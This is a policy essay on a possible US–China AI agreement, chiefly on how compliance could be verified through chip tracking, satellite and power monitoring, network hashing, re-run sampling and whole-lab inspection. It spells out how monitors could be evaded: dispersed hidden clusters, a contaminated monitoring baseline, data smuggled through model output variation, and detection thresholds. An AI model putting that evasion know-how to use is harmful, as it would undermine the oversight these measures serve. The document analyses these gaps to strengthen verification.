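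China's industrial policy partly supports these fears, but Chinese developers may not be running the race that Washington imagines. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same account, argues that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about leading by a few months. Both impressions could soon be out of date, because Beijing may come to believe that the winner takes everything if it keeps hearing so.

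Trump's opposition blocks a binding regime under the United Nations or any other global body for as long as it remains American policy. It does not rule out a deal between two governments. The next day he talked of joint guardrails with Xi, which is consistent with his objection if he dislikes other countries setting rules for American companies. China, at least officially, wants the UN to be the main forum. The two governments could therefore agree on a rule and still disagree about whether to adopt it through the UN.

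### Rival groupings

The United States and China have each built a group of partners around their AI industries. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its first partners included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China founded WAICO in July 2026.

Washington has asked countries to choose between the American and Chinese AI ecosystems. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed "bloc confrontation" and forcing countries to take sides, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). China also runs its own group, but so far countries can belong to both it and the American-led Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan does. Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee American trust. Singapore is a member, but under the November rule exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there.

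The separate groups of countries led by the United States and China are an obstacle to shared supply chains and, if they write competing standards, to shared tests. They have little effect on an agreement about frontier AI, because only the United States and China would have to negotiate it. They might even make that agreement easier to extend to other countries, if Washington and Beijing could each bring their partners along.

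### Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island that Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The United States sells it weapons. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips on the island, so a blockade or an invasion would cut off the hardware that American AI depends on. Chinese planners, who regard the island as Chinese, resent American rules that stop its best factories from making advanced chips for Chinese companies.

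Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted talks on unrelated subjects. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute over Taiwan could also end an AI dialogue, even if both delegations were satisfied with it.

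The dispute over Taiwan makes any AI agreement between Washington and Beijing fragile, but it does not rule out any kind of agreement, because none needs to settle Taiwan's status. Agreements that need frequent meetings are the most vulnerable. During a crisis over Taiwan, the two governments would most need an incident channel but might be least willing to answer it.

### Ties between companies and the military

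American officials worry that whatever Chinese AI companies learn or buy will reach the People's Liberation Army. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. According to Graylin and colleagues, Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against American designations they call unjustified, while Huawei has accepted that its own is permanent.

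The worry is reasonable, since the same general-purpose model can write office software and help plan a cyberattack. But Chinese officials could raise the same worry about American companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, regards the hacking capabilities of American models as a threat to China's infrastructure.

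Ties between AI laboratories and the armed forces block any agreement under which one side would hand over chips, closed model weights or detailed results from hacking tests. They also make it hard to limit civilian AI alone, because neither government would believe that the other's laboratories were keeping their work from the military. Agreements about the militaries themselves can avoid this problem. For example, the commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches did not require either country to say which companies supply its army.

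### Censorship, surveillance and human rights

American and Chinese officials disagree about which uses of AI are harmful. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision on its trade blacklist for their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. China denies the abuses and calls the measures interference in its internal affairs. Some American supporters of chip controls see human rights as a reason to keep the controls even if China becomes a reliable partner on safety.

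In a September essay, Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*. To an American reader, that threat includes a chatbot that answers questions about the Communist Party honestly. Washington also has views about what models should say. Kratsios complained in his April memo that distillers could undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

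American sceptics fear that a joint safety agreement would make censorship look respectable. The risk depends on how the negotiators word it. If the two governments defined a serious AI incident to include the spread of politically harmful content, Beijing could use the agreement's incident channel to complain about an American chatbot's criticism of Xi. Limiting the definition to events such as intrusions into hospital networks would avoid this problem.

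The conflict over rights probably rules out a broad treaty with China that would effectively limit how governments use AI on their own citizens. It need not prevent an agreement to keep AI from helping terrorists make pathogens, but an American president who signed one would still have to defend working with a government that uses AI to monitor its own people.

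## How could compliance be checked in either country?

David Sacks told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States had no way to verify whether China kept a promise about AI, and that slowing down anyway would "hand the whole ball game to China", according to the Associated Press. He was largely right that verification isn't possible yet, as neither country can reliably check how the other uses its data centres. But researchers have worked out plausible ways to do so and are testing some of them on real hardware.

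*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates whether compliance with several kinds of agreement could be verified, first for immediate use and then after five years of serious effort. Rules on what data centres may compute go from "no" to "yes". Rules on AI-enabled weapons only go from "very limited" to "limited", because no army wants foreigners examining its equipment. The ratings are more cautious than they look, since the paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as a laboratory being able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

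### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that an inspecting country would have to confirm:

- The other country's declared AI work really happened as declared.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known data centres are not also doing undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

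A government that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim the other side was worst at checking. Inspectors therefore have to reach the required detection rate even on that claim. In the earlier payoff examples, the required rate was between a quarter and two thirds.

The difficulty of finding hidden data centres depends on how many chips a violation takes. A chip about as fast as an Nvidia H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

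10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200. A cheater could use fewer chips by training for longer. With 10,000 chips, the larger run would take about nine and a half months.

The main methods of checking differ in what they reveal, what they cost and how ready they are:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
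|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Audits of a few suppliers | Usable where suppliers cooperate |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Analysts' time, and access to utility records | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site holds the declared equipment | Letting foreigners into sensitive sites | Long practised in nuclear arms control |
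| Power sensors | Roughly what kind of work a chip is doing, and how much | Up to one sensor per chip | Prototype on one chip |
| Network monitoring | Which data entered and left | Devices on every outside cable | Detailed design, first pilots |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared result | A separate, secure cluster | Pilot on one rack |
| Security features in chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Possibly replacing millions of chips | Available, but probably not secure enough |
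| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Low | Could start soonest |

### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because only a few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that would follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Few companies would have to disclose their records. Besides TSMC and ASML, the most important are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make the chips' high-bandwidth memory.

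This would work better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million have Chinese owners and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. More research could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A single owner is very unlikely to have them all, but 32,000 chips would be only about 3 percent of them.

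Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how many AI chips are in China. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled in, enough for about 20 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Even companies that use these chips only for harmless work have a reason to hide them, because declaring them would expose the smugglers. An amnesty might persuade companies to declare many of the chips, but Washington would then have to accept that its export controls had failed to keep them out.

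Rented chips are easier to find, but inspectors who visit only China will miss a model that a Chinese laboratory trains in Malaysia. Baker and colleagues therefore want every state that hosts large amounts of compute to accept the rules, because a state that did not could break them itself or rent chips to a country that wanted to. The American rule of November 2026 gives data centres abroad a reason to find out whether their customers are Chinese, but it does not help Beijing find out what American companies rent.

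Any count based on foreign suppliers would miss the chips China makes itself, which is a growing problem. Inspectors would need access to the factories where SMIC makes chips for Huawei. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, so if inspectors missed 4 percent of it, China would have enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Beijing would find American chips even harder to count, because the same run would take 0.14 percent of the computing power that Nvidia produces this year.

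### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and releases nearly all of it as heat. It usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, while most commercial buildings with cooling towers in the United States are much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

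Small data centres are hard to identify. One with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help with larger sites because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The inspected country's utilities would also have to hand over the records.

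A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would draw roughly 32 megawatts, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. A run of 10²⁵ operations would draw about 3 megawatts and probably escape notice. Runs on China's domestic chips would be harder to hide because those chips use more power for the same computation. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, the 10²⁶ run would need 67 megawatts, about as much as 67,000 H100s draw.

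These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The hardware needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations falls within that range. But their figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

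A cheater could also divide 32,000 chips among 40 ordinary buildings, with 800 in each, and satellites would be of little use in finding them. Sales records and witnesses might still expose the project, because people would have to buy, install and connect the chips.

### Why limits on compute weaken over time

Researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell to a third every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take little more than 10²⁵ in two years, and the cheater would need about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. Satellites can find a hidden data centre of the larger size, but they would usually miss the smaller one.

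On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A treaty that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models, some of which had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot judge training compute well from a finished model.

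The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. Existing proposals for a ban on larger training runs set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 320 chips for 90 days. One proposal would monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. At that scale, inspectors would be monitoring universities and ordinary businesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that such low limits would disrupt much harmless work, and recommends supplementing limits on compute with tests of what models can do.

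Those tests require access to the model, so they cannot detect a model that a country is hiding. Baker and colleagues accept that counting chips cannot control a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments and companies prepare defences against what others will later be able to build. If defenders needed more time, states could also limit chip production, at considerable cost.

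### Checking the declared data centres

#### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can count the racks in a data centre and compare serial numbers with sales records. Baker and colleagues propose adding cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and visits during construction to check for secret rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency does both at nuclear sites. Officials of the host country could accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

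Inspectors learn much less from counting chips than from weighing uranium, because uranium is dangerous mainly as a material, while with chips they also need to know what is being computed.

#### Power sensors

Training and answering questions place different demands on a chip, so they use electricity differently. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip's current while it was idle or running a finished model. A program learned this pattern and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among permitted work. The program detected all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

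The program did not need examples of forbidden training. That is an advantage over earlier monitors, which learned from such examples and were worse at detecting training disguised in ways those examples didn't cover. In one study that Kimpson cites, one such disguise reduced detection to 43 percent.

Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. The result also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

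False alarms would be a problem at scale. One per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,600 an hour in a data centre with 32,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by requiring several neighbouring chips to trigger at once, but there may still be too many to handle.

Sensors can also estimate the total amount of computing, which inspectors can compare with what the operator has declared. A project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* aims to keep the error in this estimate to 10 percent or less. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is enough for three of the smaller training runs above. Inspectors therefore cannot enforce a tight limit in a very large data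 centre with power measurements alone.

#### Network monitoring

A secret computation is of limited use if its results cannot leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a monitoring device on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The device calculates a "hash" of the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

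Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must present the matching data at a secure facility, where computers check that the data came from declared work. If the operator altered the data after it was hashed, the hashes would not match.

The number of checks depends on how much cheating the inspectors want to catch, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability

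1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, they have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand.

Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives each side a copy of the signals. The operator can confirm that the monitor sends out only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them. Cankaya and colleagues had not built a demonstration device when they published the design, but they think a small team of engineers could build one in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time.

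Its main weakness is that AI models produce slightly unpredictable answers, and an operator could hide information in that variation. In the worst case considered, this would be enough to smuggle out a large model within days. The design also assumes that the building has no other means of communication, so it needs guards and cameras.

Monitoring the outside cables does not stop secret work inside. Adding taps between the racks would help, but Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at that level misses data that stay within one rack. Baker and colleagues say that capturing traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

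#### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can test a laboratory's account of a training run by repeating part of it. Suppose a laboratory declares a run and saves the model at 1,000 points during training. The inspectors choose ten of the intervals between these points at random and repeat the training for each on a separate cluster, using the saved model and the declared data. If the results match, they can be more confident that the laboratory did what it said. This takes about 1 percent of the original computing. If the laboratory had falsified a tenth of the intervals, the inspectors would have a 65 percent chance of noticing.

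The results may not match exactly even if the laboratory is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *DiFR* (2025) presents a statistical test for a finished model's answers. Inspectors run the declared model on the same questions and check whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding, or whether they suggest that the operator used another model or other settings. Software that always calculates in the same order would allow a stricter test. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has already published such software for its own models.

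The separate cluster must be acceptable to both countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and run the computers while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the room, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues likewise combine monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one jointly verified data centre for the sensitive analysis.

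Verification is harder when the hardware comes from both countries. To exactly repeat a calculation run on Huawei chips, American inspectors would need the same chips, which they might suspect of having hidden functions. They could instead ask the laboratory to adapt its program to other chips, then check that the results roughly match. Inspectors could also imitate an AI chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, which makes it practical only for tiny samples.

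Matching results also do not prove that the work was permitted. A laboratory could honestly declare a training run that breaks the rules, or use data designed to fool the test. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the total compute, or the split between training and use, would not be enough to stop a determined cheater. Inspectors would have to examine what the laboratory trained, using tests both governments had agreed on.

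Imperfect checks could still slow a cheater down. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that strong measures could cause a delay of at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. One such measure is accounting for more than 95 percent of a data centre's computation, which would leave less than 5 percent for secret work.

#### Security features in the chips

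A chip could keep a record of what it runs and sign it with a secret key. Many chips already have "secure boot", which is meant to let them start only with approved software. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of "confidential computing", which lets two parties combine their data in a calculation without revealing the data to each other. The British AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic in a pilot for confidential safety tests.

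This is in principle the most precise method, because the chip handles the actual code and data, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could defeat the current features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this technology. Engineers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

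Another problem is that American inspectors would have to trust the records that Huawei's chips keep of what Huawei's customers do, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust the records from Nvidia's. Some proposals go further and would have chips block forbidden work. Such a lock could enforce an agreement automatically, but whoever controlled it could also shut down the other country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

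### Employees as a source of evidence

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres. Inspectors could interview employees privately about their own work and compare the answers. Regular meetings with each employee would give potential whistleblowers a chance to speak without having to contact the inspectors first.

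Neither country would need new equipment for this, so it could begin much sooner than most technical monitoring. It would also strengthen the other checks, because a government that wanted to tamper with sensors or chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

A government might prevent whistleblowing by giving the secret work to a small, loyal team and watching its members closely. Both countries might also be tempted to treat a whistleblower as a spy. An agreement could make reports to inspectors lawful, keep them anonymous and offer rewards, but it could not guarantee that employees would believe those promises. AI is also making whistleblowing a weaker check, because a forbidden project will need fewer people if AI agents do more of the research.

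Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But a government that finds a violation this way may withhold its evidence to protect a source, and then other countries have to take its word.

Several imperfect methods together can be much better than one. Suppose chip records, intelligence work and whistleblowers each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden data centre. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. The real figure would be lower because they are not fully independent. A small, loyal team, for example, is both harder to spy on and less likely to include a whistleblower.

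### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that the United States and China could skip most of this technology by placing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They call this whole-lab inspection.

The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so the inspectors could use existing systems. AI agents would search the logs and report suspicious activity to a human.

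Such inspectors could enforce rules that a power sensor cannot. If an agreement banned AI systems from doing AI research without supervision, inspectors could find the jobs using the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also enforce limits on how long an agent may work on its own, or a rule that allows further training for safety and medicine but not for general ability. Choussat and Khoja say none of this needs a new invention, and compare it to the work of American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads by hand.

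The claim is convincing for a company that admits inspectors. A large training run leaves traces in schedules, budgets and conversations, and it would be hard to falsify them all every day. The claim is less convincing for a secret project elsewhere, because a government could comply at its well-known laboratories and do the forbidden work at a site the inspectors don't know about. To find such a site, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip sales with declared compute and check satellite images and electricity use. These methods also need no new invention, but they have the gaps described above.

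The main objection to the proposal is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would learn little that their governments could not already get, because employees move between companies, researchers publish their methods, and no AI company can reliably keep out a determined state. Even if they are right, stealing secrets takes time and may yield only some of them, whereas an inspector would have legal access to nearly everything, every day. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks partly to protect the weights, which suggests it does not think its secrets are already lost.

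American laboratories would also have more to lose, because they are ahead. Their lead might matter less during a slowdown, since both sides would be under the same limits. But if the agreement collapsed, Chinese laboratories would keep whatever their country's inspectors had learned.

Military secrets are harder to deal with. Inspectors who could read everything would see any work a laboratory does for its country's armed forces, but if the agreement exempted military work, a government could move a forbidden project under that exemption.

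A compromise would let inspectors look closely while limiting what information they can take away. They could work in a sealed room with no outside connection and report only whether they had found a violation. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors for this reason. AI auditors might be easier to accept because the company could erase their memory afterwards, though both sides would first have to trust the AI. Beijing might still refuse to let American inspectors in on any terms.

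### Prototypes in 2026

Technical methods for checking compliance are moving from papers to small trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a system it is building that monitors the network of one rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs samples of the rack's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly still require research, while those that governments could deploy now are of limited use for one.

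Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher trial in Europe with 16 H100s. The chips belong to a government-funded research institute and will keep doing their normal work. Lucid will try to show where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they are running. The institute's experts will try to defeat Lucid's system without showing Lucid their plans in advance. The project is to last 18 months, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

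An independent attack is a better test of a verification method than a demonstration by its inventor, because inventors tend to test the kinds of cheating they have already thought of. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field graded several practical tasks as "not on track", including securing the computers that re-run the work and ensuring that network monitors are properly installed. Nobody had begun to attack the re-running methods systematically.

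Even a successful trial would leave much work to do. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one important family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

 

Engineers also need to know which rules to check. Some tools, such as network monitors, would be useful for many agreements, while others can test only one claim, for example that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo has asked governments and companies to say which claims matter most to them.

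## Would Beijing accept foreign inspection?

China has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times, but it has never joined an agreement that would let Americans or Russians count its nuclear missiles. Its record suggests that it can accept inspection by an international body under rules that bind everyone, but resists inspection that would show a rival how strong it is. American inspectors in Chinese AI laboratories would reveal that strength. Washington would also find it hard to admit Chinese inspectors, and Beijing doubts that the United States would keep an agreement because it has left others.

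### Five earlier cases

One explanation of China's record is that the country refuses limits and openness while it is behind, and accepts them once they no longer lock it into an inferior position. Five cases allow a rough test of this explanation.

| | Request to China | China's relative strength | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Don't help other states get nuclear weapons | Far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but no limit on them | Joined, with inspections only at civilian sites it offered |
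| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Give up chemical weapons and open industry to inspectors | No disadvantage, since every member must disarm | Joined, with regular inspections |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Stop all nuclear test explosions | Far less test experience than the United States | Signed but has not ratified |
| US–Russian nuclear limits, from 2019 | Accept caps and inspections | Far behind, with less than an eighth as many warheads as either even in 2026 | Refused |
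| Arms control talks with Washington, 2023–24 | Be more open about nuclear forces and reduce risks | Still well behind, but growing fast | Held one meeting, then suspended the talks |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of China. It recognises five states, including China, as nuclear powers and lets them keep their weapons, while every other member must accept inspections of its nuclear material. Chinese officials had criticised the treaty as discriminatory, but Sha Zukang, later China's disarmament ambassador, said in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016) that China changed its position "because the trend was very clear". China's wish not to be left outside the treaty may therefore have mattered as much as relative strength.

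Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the best evidence that China can accept foreign inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to the government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997, and more than any other member has received. The number is high partly because China has a large chemical industry and declares the most plants.

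In China, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons mostly visit plants that the government has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a "challenge inspection", in which one member demands a search of a suspicious site in another, but no member is known to have requested one. The host of such a search may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to examine the computers.

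China signed the nuclear test ban while it was behind, which is evidence against the idea that it refuses limits until it catches up. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, counts 45 Chinese tests and 1,050 American ones. He writes that the ban kept China's warheads at a low technical level, especially in reliability and new designs.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, only after finishing a last series of tests that July. It had wanted to go on testing and, with France, prevented negotiators from concluding the treaty before 1996, according to the Acronym Institute. In 1964, after testing its first bomb, China had called the previous year's partial test ban a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New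 Era of Arms Control?*.

Chinese negotiators fought hardest over how an inspection could start. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* names possible abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which China would not give way late in the talks. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, China also objected to letting governments use their own intelligence to request an inspection on the same basis as data from the treaty's monitoring stations. The United States had the best satellites, so it would have been the most likely accuser. The final text allows both kinds of evidence, but 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve each inspection.

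China has never had to admit inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and some of them, including China and the United States, haven't. China does have six certified monitoring stations on its territory.

China refused the nuclear limits of New START, which expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Wu's *Trilateral arms control initiative* (2019) reports that in April 2019 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the administration wanted to include China. Beijing's position has hardly changed since. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it would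 be neither fair nor reasonable to involve China in disarmament talks. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* reports her remarks alongside estimates of 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian.

But a cap at New START's level of 1,550 warheads would not have constrained China, whose whole stockpile is well below that. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed launchers even if it puts missiles in all its launchers. Inspection was probably the greater problem. A country with few missiles is safer if an attacker doesn't know where they all are, and inspectors might find out. Beijing may also have feared that talks would end in a freeze at existing levels, which would have preserved its inferiority.

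The fifth case has little to do with relative strength. When American and Chinese officials met for nuclear talks in November 2023, the Americans asked for openness and risk reduction, not limits. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's nuclear position had barely changed in the eight months between. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists a little over $1 billion in sales and transfers that Washington had approved since the meeting, including $360 million of drones and loitering munitions.

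### How much is enough?

The test ban is good evidence that China sees value in some agreements that limit its own forces, although CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) notes that American experts often say otherwise. China seems to have waited to sign until it had run enough tests for a deterrent it could rely on. It did not wait for equality, since it had run less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States.

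China has been slower to accept openness than limits. In its 2025 white paper, China says that each country should decide for itself how open to be about its nuclear forces, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. China told the United States in advance about missile tests in 2024 and 2026, but it has rejected calls for a new agreement that would require such notice.

If China becomes more open to inspection as it grows stronger, signs of this should appear soon, because its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts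 first. The omission is weak evidence of greater openness, especially a month after Mao's refusal. According to Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*, Sha has suggested that China could declare that it will "eventually accept nuclear verification", but he made the timing of China's participation depend on American cuts.

If this record is a guide, Beijing would refuse a freeze on AI today and might accept one when it thinks it has enough. A nuclear power has enough warheads when it could survive an attack and strike back, and extra warheads add less after that, but nobody knows how much AI is enough. If Chinese leaders come to believe, as Trump does, that whoever wins in AI wins, they will not be satisfied with second place at any level of capability. They could be ready for limits much sooner if they mainly want AI to spread through the economy.

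Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, so Beijing would give up little by letting foreigners test those. It has more to hide about chips. Inspectors checking China's total compute would need some of its most sensitive information, because an accurate count would expose smuggled hardware and show how much Chinese laboratories depend on compute they rent abroad.

Beijing's refusal might lead to a narrower agreement instead of none. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, the only category that would have needed intrusive inspections. Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on those inspections, so China is not the only country to find them hard to accept.

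### Secrecy law and the Party

Chinese law would make it risky for a company to cooperate with foreign inspectors without clear government approval. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. An organisation that wants to show a state secret to a foreigner needs approval from a national or provincial authority. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. Under the Cybersecurity Law, operators of critical infrastructure must keep important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad, so inspectors would probably have to do their analysis inside the country.

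The Counter-Espionage Law could be the biggest obstacle to interviews with employees. Since 2023 its definition of spying has included passing on documents or data that bear on national security, even if they are not state secrets. An engineer who answered an inspector's question honestly might later face a spying charge. A treaty would need to protect such people explicitly, and Chinese courts and security services would have to respect that protection.

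Beijing can authorise foreign inspections despite these laws, as it does for chemical inspectors and has done for American audit regulators. For years Chinese authorities kept those regulators from inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors then spent weeks examining files in Hong Kong, and that December their agency announced that it had obtained complete access.

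Wu argues that pressure is counterproductive because it confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a tool for restraining China. The audit dispute suggests that pressure can work when Chinese companies have something to gain from a compromise. But audit files reveal much less about military power than an AI laboratory's records would.

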